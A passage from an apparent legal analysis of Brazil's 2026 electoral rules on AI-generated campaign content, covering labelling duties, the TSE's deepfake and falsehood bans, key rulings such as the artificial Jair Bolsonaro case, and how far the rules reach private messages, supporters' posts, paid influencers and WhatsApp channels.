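A colour-corrected photograph needs no label, even if AI made the correction, because the adjustment only improves quality. If the same tool removes a cigarette from the candidate's hand, the campaign must disclose the edit because it omits part of the image. Smoothing the candidate's skin is harder to classify. Campaigns would call it a quality adjustment, and they have probably retouched portraits for as long as they have printed posters, but making a candidate look fifteen years younger also changes how the photograph portrays them.

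A jingle sung by a synthetic voice needs a label at the start because AI created the sound. A campaign might call the jingle a *vinheta* to claim the exception. That could work for a three-second musical signature, but it is a poor argument for a full song with lyrics asking for votes. If the voice imitates a famous singer, the deepfake ban also applies.

An AI-generated crowd is the best test of the montage exception. Pasting real supporters next to a candidate is close to the court's own example of a customary montage, but generating ten thousand people who do not exist creates a new image and is not customary. Labeling the image may not make it legal, because Article 9-C separately prohibits fabricated content that spreads plainly untrue facts and could upset the balance of the election. A generated picture of a packed square might meet that description if a campaign presented it as proof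 of turnout at a rally.

The rules for AI dubbing depend on whose voice the audience hears. If a neutral synthetic narrator translates a candidate's speech into Spanish, the campaign must label the video because AI has replaced the original sound. If the software clones the candidate's own voice, the result looks like a deepfake, which the 2024 text bans even when the person has consented. The text makes no exception for good reasons, though a candidate might have one, such as addressing an Indigenous community in its own language.

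A speech or post written by a language model needs no label under Article 9-B, because the duty concerns multimedia content and the manipulation of images or sounds. O Popular nevertheless listed texts among the formats covered in its guide to the rules. The rule on print mentions "content produced by artificial intelligence" without that qualification, but it is unlikely to extend the duty to a leaflet's wording, since it only determines where to put a notice that the main clause already requires. The court also rejected the proposal that included a notice for AI-assisted text. A campaign must still disclose a synthetic voice that reads the text aloud, and a campaign chatbot must identify itself even if it only writes.

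Congress could change which content needs a label. *Inteligência Artifical nas Eleições*, a list from the Câmara dos Deputados, the lower house, includes Bill 450 of 2026, which deals with labels for political content that algorithms generate or amplify during the election period. Including amplified content would extend the duty well beyond Article 9-B, potentially to a genuine video that a recommendation system had promoted.

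The article has no exception for satire, so an AI parody that counts as election advertising needs a label. The forensic foundation asked the court to confirm this and to allow a form of notice that would not spoil the work. The court declined, so the general rule still applies to satire.

### Whether a label is enough

The most direct criticism of labelling in the consultation came from an unnamed contributor who wanted to ban AI in election advertising except to improve picture and sound quality. Even those uses would have needed a notice. The contributor argued that many of Brazil's 156 million voters do not know what "synthetic content" means, and that the harm is irreversible once a deepfake goes viral because a correction hardly ever reaches the people who saw it. The TSE rejected the ban.

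The argument about vocabulary is fairly weak, because the contributor cited no survey or experiment on how voters understand such notices, and a campaign can write "made with AI". The argument about irreversible harm is better, but it applies mainly to deceptive content, which the resolution bans with or without a label. It gives little reason to prohibit a labelled jingle or an animated map of new hospitals.

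Electoral prosecutors also see labels as only part of the answer. In a Ministério Público Federal (2026) recommendation, prosecutors in Rio Grande do Norte described the 2026 amendment as keeping the labelling duty and adding an absolute ban on some uses of AI. An interview in Correio Braziliense (2026) that July gave a reason for stricter rules near the vote, which was that even labelling is not enough to neutralise the risk of manipulation in the final period. The court accepted this when it banned new AI content around voting day "even if labelled". But that ban covers only the period around the vote, and in August rivals and journalists still have weeks to answer a misleading video.

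One argument for allowing labelled AI is that much of its use is harmless. A general ban would burden a campaign too small to afford a studio as heavily as one that fabricates a scandal. It would also be harder to reconcile with Article 105's bar on restricting rights, because prohibition restricts them more than disclosure does. Justice Mendonça drew a related distinction in August, when he proposed reserving the term "deepfake" for audio and video realistic enough to create a false impression of authenticity (Fonseca, 2026, *Mendonça propõe ao TSE critério para definir deepfake nas eleições*). The court's ruling of 1 September was also based on realism (Meio News, 2026, *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake*). Labelling therefore matters more than before, because AI content outside the narrower ban can still need a notice.

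Labelling could also make unlabelled AI content more believable, because some voters who learn that AI content carries a notice may assume that a video without one is real. This risk grows with the share of AI content that goes unlabelled.

### How far campaigns complied

That share was large in 2026. If the duty covered every AI item VigIA had found on official campaign accounts by late September, campaigns complied about two-thirds of the time.

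The true rate could be higher or lower. Some of the unlabelled items may have been montages, logos or other material that needs no label, which would make the campaigns look worse than they were. But a campaign that wrote "AI" in tiny letters at the end of a video may count as having disclosed it, even though Article 9-B requires a prominent notice at the start. VigIA's collection of suspicious content is also not a random sample of campaign advertising.

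Unlabelled posts from other users are less often clear violations, because an ordinary user's joke or opinion may not be election advertising. Meta's Ad Library can help researchers count the paid advertisements whose sponsors declared that they used AI. To estimate compliance, researchers would also need to find the advertisements whose sponsors used AI without declaring it.

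## Deepfakes: what is banned even with a label

Brazilian campaigns can lawfully use most AI content if they label it. However, Article 9-C of the advertising resolution bans deepfakes and fabricated content that spreads falsehoods, even with a label. In May 2026 the TSE held that a deepfake was unlawful even without proof that it could mislead voters. On 1 September, in a case about an artificial Jair Bolsonaro, it decided that content must look real to count as a deepfake.

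### Two bans in one article

The TSE wrote Article 9-C in 2024. Its opening paragraph (the falsehood ban) prohibits election advertising that uses fabricated or manipulated content to spread claims that are notoriously untrue or taken out of context. The content must also be capable of damaging the balance of the contest or the integrity of the electoral process. An accuser has to establish all of these elements. The ban applies whether or not AI was used, so it also covers a photograph doctored by hand.

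The falsehood ban omits the word "gravely", which the court usually puts before "decontextualised" elsewhere in the resolution. As written, the ban therefore covers milder losses of context, although the requirement of potential damage probably excludes trivial cases. That requirement is vague. Coura, Liz and Gomes (2026), in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa*, objected that it comes with no indicators, such as how far the content spread, and so could lead judges to decide similar cases differently.

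Only factual claims can be untrue, and much campaign talk is opinion. Justice Mendonça explained the difference in the TSE's *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), the 14 August judgment on the video that linked Lula's opponents to militias. Accusing a candidate of being close to criminals, or of tolerating them, may be political criticism, but claiming that the candidate took a criminal organisation's money, met its members or diverted funds is a factual allegation that needs at least some basis in reality.

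Paragraph 1 of the same article (the deepfake ban) prohibits synthetic audio or video, digitally generated or manipulated, that creates, replaces or alters a person's image or voice in order to harm or favour a candidacy. The ban covers living, dead and fictitious people, and applies even if the person has agreed. The content does not have to be false or threaten the election to be banned.

| Example | Falsehood ban | Deepfake ban, as written in 2024 |
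|---|---|---|
| AI video of a rival confessing to a theft that never happened | Applies | Applies |
| Doctored photograph of a rival embracing a drug trafficker | Applies | Does not apply, because it covers only audio and video |
| Real speech, cut to reverse its meaning | Applies | Probably does not apply, because nothing is synthetic |
| Candidate's cloned voice reading the candidate's real programme | Does not apply | Applies, even with consent |

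The 2024 text prohibits a cloned voice even when every word is true, the candidate has approved it, and the campaign uses a label to disclose how it made the audio.

### The overlap with labelled AI

Coura and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the word "deepfake", which appeared in 2017 in Reddit communities that swapped celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. But current generators can imitate a person without any original video.

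Article 9-B allows campaigns to use AI to create or replace images and sounds if they label them, while the deepfake ban prohibits creating or replacing a person's image or voice. Both rules cover a labelled AI video of a candidate touring a hospital that has not been built. When "deepfake" meant a face swapped into existing footage, lawyers could apply the ban to face swaps and Article 9-B to new video. Coura and colleagues found no workable test in the resolution for separating the two now, and compared the result to self-service, with each side picking the article that suits its case.

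A judge can reconcile the two articles by treating the deepfake ban as the special rule for people in audio and video, and the labelling duty as the general rule for everything else. But nearly all campaign videos have people in them, so this reading would let campaigns use labelled AI for little beyond scenery, music, animated charts and still pictures.

Coura and colleagues describe a case from the 2024 São Paulo mayoral race in which Tabata Amaral's campaign replaced a deepfake with a version made with a different image-manipulation technique, which the ban did not cover. A complaint against the campaign failed. The researchers blame how the lawyers presented the case and how the court analyzed it, but the technical distinction also gave the campaign a way around the ban.

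They would have banned any manipulation that reuses identifiable existing material to simulate a real person, and allowed labeled new AI creations that imitate no specific person. The falsehood ban would cover lies made with any technique. Protecting identity is the better half of this proposal. The condition about existing material would be hard to apply, since a generator that can produce a convincing Lula was presumably trained on existing pictures of him, and an accuser could seldom show which ones.

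There is also disagreement about whether consent should matter. Coura and colleagues accept that third parties should not be allowed to simulate someone even with that person's permission, because the person might consent under pressure or as a tactic. But they object that the current wording also covers dubbing and avatars that candidates make of themselves, which can cut costs and make campaigns more accessible.

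### How courts applied the ban to the 2024 elections

The 2024 municipal elections were the first test of Article 9-C. In a University of Brasília dissertation, Azevedo analysed 101 regional electoral court judgments from those elections, including judges' grounds for finding a deepfake. One disputed point was whether a fake had to be capable of doing harm. *Construindo Consensos*, a technical note on the 2024 cases from IDP, a Brazilian teaching and research institute, has a chapter on this question.

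In the state of Paraíba, a candidate's video appeared to show a famous presenter announcing her candidacy on *Jornal Nacional*, a national television news programme, and praising her. According to the regional court, TRE-PB, the first judge found that the video breached the deepfake ban, even though the judge thought the manipulation was evident just from watching it.

The leading case came from Fortaleza, the capital of Ceará. Evandro Leitão, a candidate for mayor, posted a TikTok video in which AI had altered the speech of Barack Obama, Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo so that they appeared to declare themselves "closed with Leitão" (firmly on his side). The first judge fined Leitão R$15,000. The regional court cancelled the fine because it did not believe such a video could favour or harm a candidacy, or even affect voters' state of mind. Justice Villas Bôas Cueva of the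 TSE restored the fine, and Leitão appealed to the full court.

His lawyers argued that the ban targeted subtle manipulation that voters would not notice. They described the video as humorous and crudely edited, and cited a Supreme Court ruling that freedom of expression protects satire and exaggeration. They said the regional courts had settled on requiring a deepfake to look real. They also argued that the deepfake ban, as a paragraph of Article 9-C, applied only when the conditions in the article's opening sentence were met, so a harmless joke could not breach it.

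The court unanimously rejected all of this in an online session that ended on 8 May 2026. In the TSE's *Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118* (2026), Cueva held that falsifying digital content for electoral purposes was enough to break the ban, "regardless of proof of potential to mislead the voter", because the ban has an "objective nature".

The judges used "objective" to mean that the act itself is the breach, whatever its effect and however many people believed the video. A judge has to find that the campaign used synthetic audio or video to change someone's image or voice, and that it did so to help or hurt a candidate. The TSE disagreed with the regional court partly over the words "to harm or favour". The regional court had considered whether the video *could* favour Leitão, while the TSE was satisfied that he had posted it for that purpose.

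Cueva cited two 2025 decisions by single justices. In a case from the state of São Paulo, Mendonça upheld a fine over an AI video that contained an invented statement by Donald Trump supporting a coalition's candidate. In a case from Pernambuco, Justice Floriano de Azevedo Marques left in place a ruling against an Instagram video that altered a person's image and voice.

An objective rule is practical in a campaign because judges can apply it within hours, without evidence about what voters believed, and campaigns know they must not fabricate anyone's speech. But it treats a clumsy joke about Tom Cruise the same as a forged confession. It also leaves no obvious room for AI caricature, which alters a person's image too.

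### The artificial Jair Bolsonaro

In late July the Liberal Party held the convention that made Flávio Bolsonaro its presidential candidate. His father could not attend because he was under house arrest in Brasília, serving a sentence of 27 years and three months for plotting a coup. An AI avatar of him opened the convention, which the party also streamed on YouTube. The avatar said he was "imprisoned and silenced by an arbitrary decision" and asked the delegates to receive Flávio "with open arms", according to The Brazilian Report's *An AI Bolsonaro tests Brazil's election courts*.

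By the next day, the Workers' Party-led federation, a formal alliance with two smaller parties, had complained to the TSE that the video was early campaigning and a banned deepfake.

Flávio's lawyers answered that the video contained no request for votes and that watermarks clearly disclosed the use of AI. They called the avatar a "technological doll" and compared it to the paper dolls and masks that campaigns have always used, according to Mac Cord's *Ex-presidente não autorizou vídeo, diz defesa* (2026). The comparison is only partly convincing, because a mask also shows Bolsonaro's face, but the avatar gave a new speech in his voice, including the line "the future is Flávio Bolsonaro president".

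Supreme Court Justice Alexandre de Moraes, who oversees Jair Bolsonaro's sentence, also responded to the video. He had barred Bolsonaro from using social media, even through other people, and gave Bolsonaro's lawyers 48 hours to explain whether he had authorised the video. If he had, Moraes wrote, it would be a serious new breach of the court's orders and could send him from house arrest to a closed prison. If he had not, the party and Flávio might have committed the offence of "deep fake", which Moraes described as using synthetic content to associate a person with a candidate without the person's express authorisation.

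The lawyers replied that their client had not authorised it and could not have. His visits had been suspended since 17 July, and Flávio was under a 90-day ban from seeing him. They added that his sons had openly used his public image in politics for years and that he had never objected.

Moraes's description does not match Article 9-C, under which consent makes no difference. The article's rule suits this case better, because if the video's legality had depended on consent, the court would have needed a reliable answer from a man who could go to prison for saying he had consented.

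José Jance Marques, a lawyer who researches AI at the University of Brasília, said in Souza's *Uso de IA na disputa divide STF e TSE* (2026) that the resolution did not prohibit people from making avatars of themselves. He also doubted that anyone could have made this avatar without Bolsonaro's participation, because cloning platforms make the subject read phrases and codes live before creating a clone. This is weak evidence about the video because it applies only if the party used a platform with such checks.

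By mid-August, the TSE's justices disagreed about how far the deepfake ban reached and were unsure what penalties to apply, according to Fuzeira's *O que esperar do veredicto do TSE sobre o uso de deepfakes* (2026). They met behind closed doors on 18 August. Nunes Marques, the case's rapporteur, wanted at least a minimum consensus, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Nunes Marques pauta julgamento sobre deepfake de Bolsonaro para próxima terça-feira* (2026). He had already told the press that nobody should criminalise the use of AI.

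Borges (2026) reports in *André Mendonça propõe amenizar entendimento de deepfake* that no consensus emerged and that Mendonça then proposed his looser definition based on realism. Lima (2026), in *TSE flutua entre divergências internas sobre o uso da IA nas campanhas*, still described a divided court on 26 August. Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026) reported on the day of the judgment that the outcome could affect more than 50 other cases, some about simulated endorsements and nonexistent opinion polls.

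### The ruling of 1 September

The court refused the federation's urgent request by four votes to three. Mendonça, Dias Toffoli and Antonio Carlos Ferreira joined Nunes Marques. Cueva, Floriano de Azevedo Marques and Estela Aranha dissented.

The court also adopted a new definition for future cases. According to Meio News' *TSE decide que só IA com elevado nível de realidade é irregular* (2026), AI content is now a deepfake only if it is realistic enough to simulate a real recording and is meant to create, reproduce or alter a person's image, voice or statement. The person may still be living, dead or fictitious. The realism requirement is the main change from the 2024 text. The new wording also adds "reproduce", which fits an avatar that imitates someone faithfully.

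Realism did not decide the Bolsonaro case, however. The majority's argument was roughly this:

1. The deepfake ban applies only to election advertising.
2. The avatar's endorsement addressed party members at a party event, so it was not advertising to voters.
3. Streaming the event did not automatically turn the endorsement into advertising.
4. The ban therefore did not apply, however lifelike the avatar was.

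The court accepted the first premise by five votes to two. Aranha voted with the majority, and Cueva and Floriano voted against. The text can support either view. The words "in election advertising" appear in the falsehood ban but not in the deepfake ban. Brazilian lawyers usually read a paragraph together with the opening of its article, which supports the majority's view. But Article 3-C extends all of Article 9-C to political content published outside the campaign period. That is hard to reconcile with a ban limited to advertising, unless early campaigning also counts as advertising.

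On the second premise, Nunes Marques reasoned that the convention was a closed event despite the YouTube broadcast. He said in his vote that support expressed to a party's members "is not necessarily" the same as advertising to the electorate (quoted in Abrão, 2026, *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio por vídeo de Bolsonaro*). He also did not think the use of AI at a convention was enough to show an intention to get around election law.

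The dissenters argued mainly that even if the video was lawful inside the convention, it stopped being lawful when the party streamed it live on social networks, according to Terra's *TSE define critérios para deepfake em campanha, mas não vê ilícito* (2026). This seems the stronger position on the facts, because the party chose to put a lifelike endorsement of its presidential candidate where any voter could watch it, three weeks before advertising became lawful. The majority answered that judges should consider the content, language, audience and context of each statement, and not only the medium.

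The disagreement about realism was separate. Cueva thought the ban applied to any synthetic content intended to help or hurt a candidacy, however realistic it was, as he had written in the Fortaleza judgment. Floriano thought the resolution already banned deepfakes broadly. Two weeks earlier, in a separate opinion in the TSE judgment of 14 August, he had argued that a deepfake is false because it invents speech the person never uttered, even if the speech is flattering, and that voters should decide on the basis of real events.

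Floriano's argument is persuasive when applied to a forged endorsement, because a voter who admires Jair Bolsonaro may be moved by his face and voice even while knowing that they are synthetic. But if the argument depends only on invented speech, it also applies to a newspaper cartoonist who draws a speech bubble for a politician. Floriano was objecting to content that makes it *appear* that someone really said the words, and it is hard to define such content without requiring some degree of realism.

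The majority's test is closer to the harm most people fear from deepfakes, and it restricts less speech. Its weakness is that the 2024 text has no such condition, and the court declined to add one in March, when it amended the rest of the resolution. By September the campaigns had already planned their advertising, presumably with the May judgment in mind.

Three of the four justices in the September majority had also joined the May ruling. The court had already rejected the argument by Leitão's lawyers that a deepfake must look real, so it is hard to reconcile the two decisions by saying that the May ruling concerned the effect on voters and the September ruling the look of the recording. The fourth justice, Toffoli, had taken Cármen Lúcia's seat in June. Because the vote was four to three, that change may have decided the result.

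### The realism test on hard examples

Nunes Marques excluded stylised avatars, drawings and caricatures that do not look real from the definition of a deepfake, according to Terra. An AI cartoon of a rival stuffing money into a suitcase, for example, no longer counts as one. The campaign must still label the cartoon, and the ban on falsehoods still applies if it alleges a particular bribe that the rival never took.

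Sound makes cartoons harder to classify. If a cartoon of a rival speaks in a good clone of the rival's voice, viewers won't mistake the drawing for real footage, but the audio alone could pass for a real recording, and the definition of a deepfake covers voice as well as image. A cautious campaign would hire an impressionist instead, since a human imitation is not synthetic content.

The deepfake rule also covers fictitious people, which makes sense for fake witnesses. For example, a campaign could generate a video of a tearful nurse who blames the governor for closing her hospital. Although she impersonates no real person, the video meets the new definition, even if the hospital really did close, because it simulates a real recording and creates a person's image and voice to harm a candidacy.

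By the same reasoning, the ban would cover a lifelike AI actor smiling on a bus, even in a labelled advertisement. Coura and colleagues would allow fictional narrators who imitate nobody, and there is little reason to treat an AI actor more severely than a human extra. A strict judge could even apply the ban to a synthetic narrator, though an anonymous voice reading out a list of promises is hardly a "person".

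**Satire.** A parody is safe from the deepfake ban only if it does not look real. The militia video that the TSE considered in August depicted a football match between "Lula's team" and his opponents, with realistic figures of Lula, Flávio Bolsonaro and Lindbergh Farias, the federal deputy who posted it. Probably no viewer believed that the match took place, but Mendonça found the figures realistic enough to confuse part of the public, because people watch short videos quickly and without context.

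He ordered the video taken down within 24 hours and barred Farias from reposting it without a clear AI notice. The full court upheld the order unanimously. The order implied that a labelled version was acceptable, although Floriano thought the video breached both the deepfake ban and the labelling duty. Farias might be worse off under the September definition, because the video could be a deepfake, and so banned even with a label, if it is advertising and the figures are as realistic as Mendonça found. Farias's best defence would be that an imaginary football match does not simulate a real recording.

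The Fortaleza video raises a similar difficulty. A perfect imitation of Tom Cruise would look like a real recording, yet few voters would believe that he had taken sides in a Brazilian mayoral race. Meio News describes the test as whether the content is realistic enough to simulate a real recording, which would cover the imitation. Terra describes it as whether the content is realistic enough to confuse voters, which might not cover it. If the test is confusion, the TSE would have to consider how plausible the message was, which is close to the inquiry it refused to make in May.

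Whether a labelled, lifelike avatar counts as a deepfake also depends on which of the two descriptions of the test the court applies. If the court looks only at the recording, an AI candidate who appears real is a deepfake, with or without a watermark. If it considers whether voters would be confused, a campaign can argue that a prominent notice removes the confusion. The campaign could add that the TSE wrote "even if labelled" into the ban around voting day but not into the deepfake ban.

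The argument that a label makes a realistic deepfake lawful should probably fail. If it did, the deepfake ban would apply only to unlabelled deepfakes, which Article 9-B already makes unlawful, and the ban would add almost nothing except a heavier penalty. The convention video gave the court an obvious chance to settle the point because it had watermarks, but the majority did not need to decide it.

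A fake phone call with hiss and missing words can be more convincing than a clean one, because genuine leaked calls often sound like that. The phrase "simulate a real recording" covers such fakes fairly well if judges compare each one with the kind of recording it imitates. It would be a mistake to treat every blurred or noisy fake as crude.

The realism test partly resolves the complaint about overlapping rules because it depends on what voters see and hear. A convincing AI video of a candidate is a deepfake whether the maker altered old footage or generated everything from a prompt. Campaigns can no longer rely on a change of technique, as Amaral's did in 2024. But judges must now decide, often within hours, whether a video is realistic enough to count as a deepfake, and two judges may disagree about the same video.

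The test did not give Flávio Bolsonaro general permission to use deepfakes. On 22 September the TSE ordered him to delete a deepfake video or face a fine, according to TARDE's *TSE manda apagar vídeo de Flávio Bolsonaro que associa Lulinha a desvios* (2026). The video linked Lula's son Fábio Luís (Lulinha) to the diversion of money from the social-security institute. Lulinha was not the candidate, but the ban covers anyone's image or voice if the purpose is to harm a candidacy, as an attack on a president's son can. The order is weak evidence about how much realism the court requires, because the court could also have removed the video under the falsehood ban. Mendonça had given diverting funds as an example of an accusation that needs some basis in fact.

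## Election advertising: which speech the rules reach

The deepfake ban did not apply to the AI-generated Jair Bolsonaro because the TSE did not regard his endorsement as election advertising. Whether something is election advertising also matters for a fan's parody or a video in a family chat. Election advertising is communication meant to win votes for a candidate or take votes away from one, and it counts as early campaigning if someone publishes it before 16 August.

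Some AI rules apply whether or not a message counts as election advertising. For example, a chatbot provider may not recommend candidates even in a private conversation. But the duty to label AI content and the ban on deepfakes mostly depend on that classification. IDP's note on the 2024 cases has a chapter on the opposite category, the "electorally indifferent" message, and calls the concept a "master key" to the limits of the electoral courts' jurisdiction. An electoral judge has no authority over a message that has nothing to do with the election, even if it is fake.

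### What politicians may say before 16 August

Law 9.504 deals with early campaigning mainly by listing activities that do not count as it. Before 16 August, politicians may announce that they intend to run, praise their own qualities, describe their plans and ask for political support, as long as they do not explicitly ask for votes. Parties may pay for meetings that publicise their ideas, and would-be candidates may raise money through crowdfunding. The TSE's 2026 exception for spontaneous speech in universities also covers schools, community settings and social movements, but only if no party or would-be candidate finances the speech.

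Asking for support is very close to asking for votes, so in 2024 the TSE specified that a judge can infer an explicit request for votes from other expressions that mean the same as "vote for". "I'm counting on you in October" would probably qualify, while "Brazil needs a president like her" probably would not, though some judges might disagree.

Article 3-A of the advertising resolution also covers messages that contain no request for votes. Electoral content counts as early campaigning if it uses a place, means or form that is forbidden during the campaign itself. Billboards are the usual example, since candidates may not use them during the campaign. A billboard praising a would-be candidate in June can therefore be unlawful even if it doesn't mention votes.

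The same speech can have a different legal status before and after the start date. *Propaganda eleitoral na Internet* (2024) summarises rules under which a candidate who talks about work in office on a live stream on or after 16 August counts as promoting the candidacy, even without mentioning the election. A senator running for governor could make the same broadcast on 10 August as ordinary political communication.

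Lindbergh Farias posted his AI football video on 13 June, two months before the start date for campaigning. His caption did not ask anyone to vote, except perhaps through the phrase "Lula tetra". "Tetra" is a football term for a fourth title, and President Lula is seeking a fourth term. In the TSE judgment of 14 August, Justice Mendonça treated the post as negative early campaigning because it combined realistic synthetic images, a missing notice and a hostile electoral message. He did not discuss whether the law required an explicit request for votes. The order was provisional, so the court could still rule differently at the end of the case.

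### The two scope rulings of 1 September

The court voted five to two to limit the deepfake ban to election advertising. According to Meio News, it ruled four to three that streaming a party convention does not automatically turn an endorsement made there into early campaigning.

Congress authorised the TSE to regulate internet advertising, which is a good argument for limiting the ban to advertising. A ban on all synthetic speech about politicians would need some other legal basis. But the deepfake ban already covers only content meant to harm or favour a candidacy, and most such content is advertising, so the ruling changes little once the campaign has begun. It matters more in the months before, when a video can help a would-be candidate while staying within the speech that Law 9.504 allows.

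Suppose that in June a party posts a lifelike deepfake of a dead president praising its would-be candidate without asking for votes. If a judge treats deepfakes as a forbidden form of campaigning, like billboards, the video is early campaigning and the ban applies. But if the ban covers only advertising, the deepfake is not a forbidden form unless the judge first finds another reason to call the video advertising. The resolution does not settle which approach is correct.

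The justices disagreed along similar lines. Nunes Marques pointed out that the avatar made no explicit request for votes, while the dissenters thought the AI manipulation should count regardless, according to TVT News' *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026). The dissenters' approach fits better with the treatment of billboards and with the order against Farias, which all four justices of the September majority had joined. The majority could answer that Farias addressed the public and used no label, whereas the avatar spoke at a party event and carried watermarks.

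The majority's argument on streaming is the stronger one in general. Its ruling also covers human speakers. Politicians go to conventions to praise the nominee. If streaming turned every such speech into early campaigning, any party that streamed its convention would be at risk. The resolution also expressly allows politicians and parties to stream permitted pre-campaign events on their own channels, although radio and television stations and companies may not carry them.

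The avatar was a harder case than an ordinary speech. The four factors that the court told judges to weigh point in both directions:

| Factor | For an internal party message | For advertising to voters |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Endorsing the nominee is normal convention business | The avatar presented Flávio Bolsonaro as the future president |
| Language | It asked for a welcome, with no "vote for" | A judge could infer a request from equivalent wording |
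| Recipients | Party members in the hall | Anyone watching on YouTube |
| Context | A formal nominating meeting | A prepared video, three weeks before the campaign |

The result depends mostly on whether the recipients are the people in the hall or everyone the party knew would be watching. The court did not rank the factors, so judges in later cases can decide either way. The word "automatically" also allows a different outcome if a party clips the endorsement from the broadcast and promotes it to voters. After 16 August, such a clip would almost certainly be advertising.

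### Private messages and the family group

Article 33 exempts messages that people exchange consensually, in private or in restricted groups, from all of the resolution's rules on election advertising. The sender must be a natural person, so messages from parties and companies are not exempt. A voter can therefore send an unlabelled AI video or even a deepfake in such a message without breaching the advertising rules.

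If a man sends his family group a fabricated recording of a candidate confessing to bribery, relatives could forward it until it reaches thousands of other groups. Each forward is probably exempt because it is one person's message to a restricted group, and Article 33 does not limit forwarding. The recording may reach more people than a television advertisement. This would harm the candidate, but the alternative would involve electoral judges policing the messages people send their relatives.

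The exemption does not protect a campaign that made the recording and asked volunteers to plant it in family groups. The campaign is not a natural person chatting with relatives, and a judge could hold it responsible for the whole operation. The exemption also ends for any copy that someone posts publicly, such as on Instagram. It covers only the resolution's advertising rules, so producing, offering or selling a video with untrue content about candidates can still be a crime under the Electoral Code. In practice, investigators may never find out who made the recording.

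Article 33 leaves unclear when a group stops being "restricted", because it mentions neither links nor a maximum size. A group of 20 relatives plainly qualifies, while one that strangers can join through a public link probably does not. Erick Beyruth, a researcher at PUC São Paulo, a Catholic university, warned that the text gives "the impression that these environments are also immune to electoral rules", according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Election A.I. Rules Tighten but Leave Key Gaps*. That impression is largely correct for conversations between individuals but probably wrong for large open groups, and the resolution does little to make this clear to their members.

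### A supporter's own posts

Voters also have some protection when they speak in public. Under Article 27, a court may limit the online speech of an identified or identifiable voter only if it attacks the honour or image of a candidate or party, or spreads facts known to be untrue. Voters who cannot be identified do not have this protection, so it does not cover the many deepfakes VigIA found that were posted by anonymous users.

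A nurse might post, unpaid and under her own name, an unlabelled AI cartoon of Flávio Bolsonaro as his father's ventriloquist's dummy. The cartoon isn't a deepfake under the September definition because it does not look real. The labelling duty applies to election advertising, and mocking a politician may be no more than an opinion. If she adds "don't vote for him", the post looks much more like advertising. Being an ordinary voter does not settle whether her post is advertising, because private individuals may advertise for or against candidates online during the campaign.

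Even then she has a reasonable defence, because a missing label is not one of the two grounds in Article 27. Mendonça's opinion in the Farias case also helps her. He wrote that electoral courts should interfere as little as possible in public debate, and that satire and exaggeration do not by themselves justify intervention. Her main risk is that a strict judge could apply the ground of honour and image to almost any effective satire, because satire is meant to make its target look bad.

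A lifelike video of Flávio taking orders from his father would be riskier. Article 27 ends with a reference to Article 9-C, which contains both the falsehood ban and the deepfake ban. If the reference brings in the whole article, the nurse may not use a deepfake to harm a candidate, even as a joke. If it only clarifies which untrue facts a court may act against, she is safe unless the video makes a false factual claim. The narrower reading fits the word "only" in Article 27 better, but the reference is to all of Article 9-C, which supports the broader reading.

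The Farias order does not resolve this. A post by a federal deputy with a large following is easy to call campaigning, but Mendonça's concerns about realism and the missing notice would apply equally to a post by a nurse with 200 followers.

### Paid influencers and prize contests

Payment makes a political post much easier to classify. Article 29 bans paid election advertising online, except for boosting that campaigns buy openly from a platform. Paragraph 8 extends the ban to hiring people or companies to publish political content on their own profiles, pages or channels. It expressly includes competitions, rankings and prizes that offer a direct or indirect economic advantage.

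The clause on contests covers a technique that has already been used in a campaign. In 2024 a São Paulo judge suspended the social-media accounts of Pablo Marçal, a candidate for mayor, over contests that paid followers for the most-viewed clips of him. Generative AI makes such contests easier to enter, because participants can produce dozens of videos without filming anything.

A campaign that offers a phone for the best AI video of its candidate breaks paragraph 8 if contestants have to post their entries on their own profiles. Labelling every video would not help, because the breach is the payment. An unpaid influencer may post in support of the candidate. The campaign may also hire an influencer to appear in a video on the campaign's profile, because paragraph 8 concerns posts on the hired person's pages.

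It is less clear how the rules treat non-cash prizes. A candidate with millions of followers might promise to repost the best clip, and that exposure could be worth more to a small creator than a phone, so it looks like an indirect economic advantage. Ordinary advertising revenue from a platform is different, because the platform pays for views of any kind, not to obtain political posts.

A campaign might also pay people to forward AI videos to their own family groups. A judge would have good grounds to treat those messages as the campaign's own. Article 33 could seem to protect the senders, because each would be a natural person writing to a restricted group, but the exemption is meant for private conversation, and it would be odd if a campaign could buy it.

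### WhatsApp channels with an uncertain owner

Only administrators can post on a WhatsApp channel, but the public can follow it. A channel is therefore closer to a broadcaster than to a family group, and the exemption for private messages fits it poorly. In October 2026, during the runoff campaign, the TSE had to decide whether two such channels belonged to the presidential campaigns.

A campaign must register its online addresses with the electoral courts and is responsible for what it publishes there, but supporters who run a channel independently can invoke Article 27. This gives campaigns an incentive to keep aggressive channels unofficial, even if they quietly supply the content.

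Flávio Bolsonaro's campaign complained about the pro-Lula WhatsApp channel "Exército do Lula" (Lula's Army). The court's technical staff found no new false news on the channel but warned about its reach and polarising language, according to Meio News' *TSE não encontra notícias falsas em canal de Whatsapp pró-Lula* (2026). Neither the channel's reach nor its language shows who controlled it. Polarising language is also common in a runoff, and the advertising resolution does not ban it.

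Nunes Marques ordered Lula's campaign to register the channel. On 13 October, Flávio's campaign registered its own channel, "Tropa do Flávio" (Flávio's Troop) (Souza, 2026, *Campanha registra canal de WhatsApp "Tropa do Flávio" no TSE*). Nikolas Ferreira, a federal deputy from Flávio's party, had first promoted it, according to Brasil de Fato's *Enquanto TSE suspende grupo pró-Lula, canal ‘Tropa do Flávio’ dispara fake news* (2026). The left-leaning outlet complained that the court had suspended the pro-Lula group while the rival channel spread false news. Ferreira's promotion is only weak evidence that the campaign controlled the channel, but registering it made the connection official.

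Under the 2026 amendment, a campaign that left an existing address out of its candidacy papers must register it and wait 48 hours before using it. If the court applied this rule to "Tropa do Flávio", the campaign could not officially use the channel until 15 October, ten days before the runoff.

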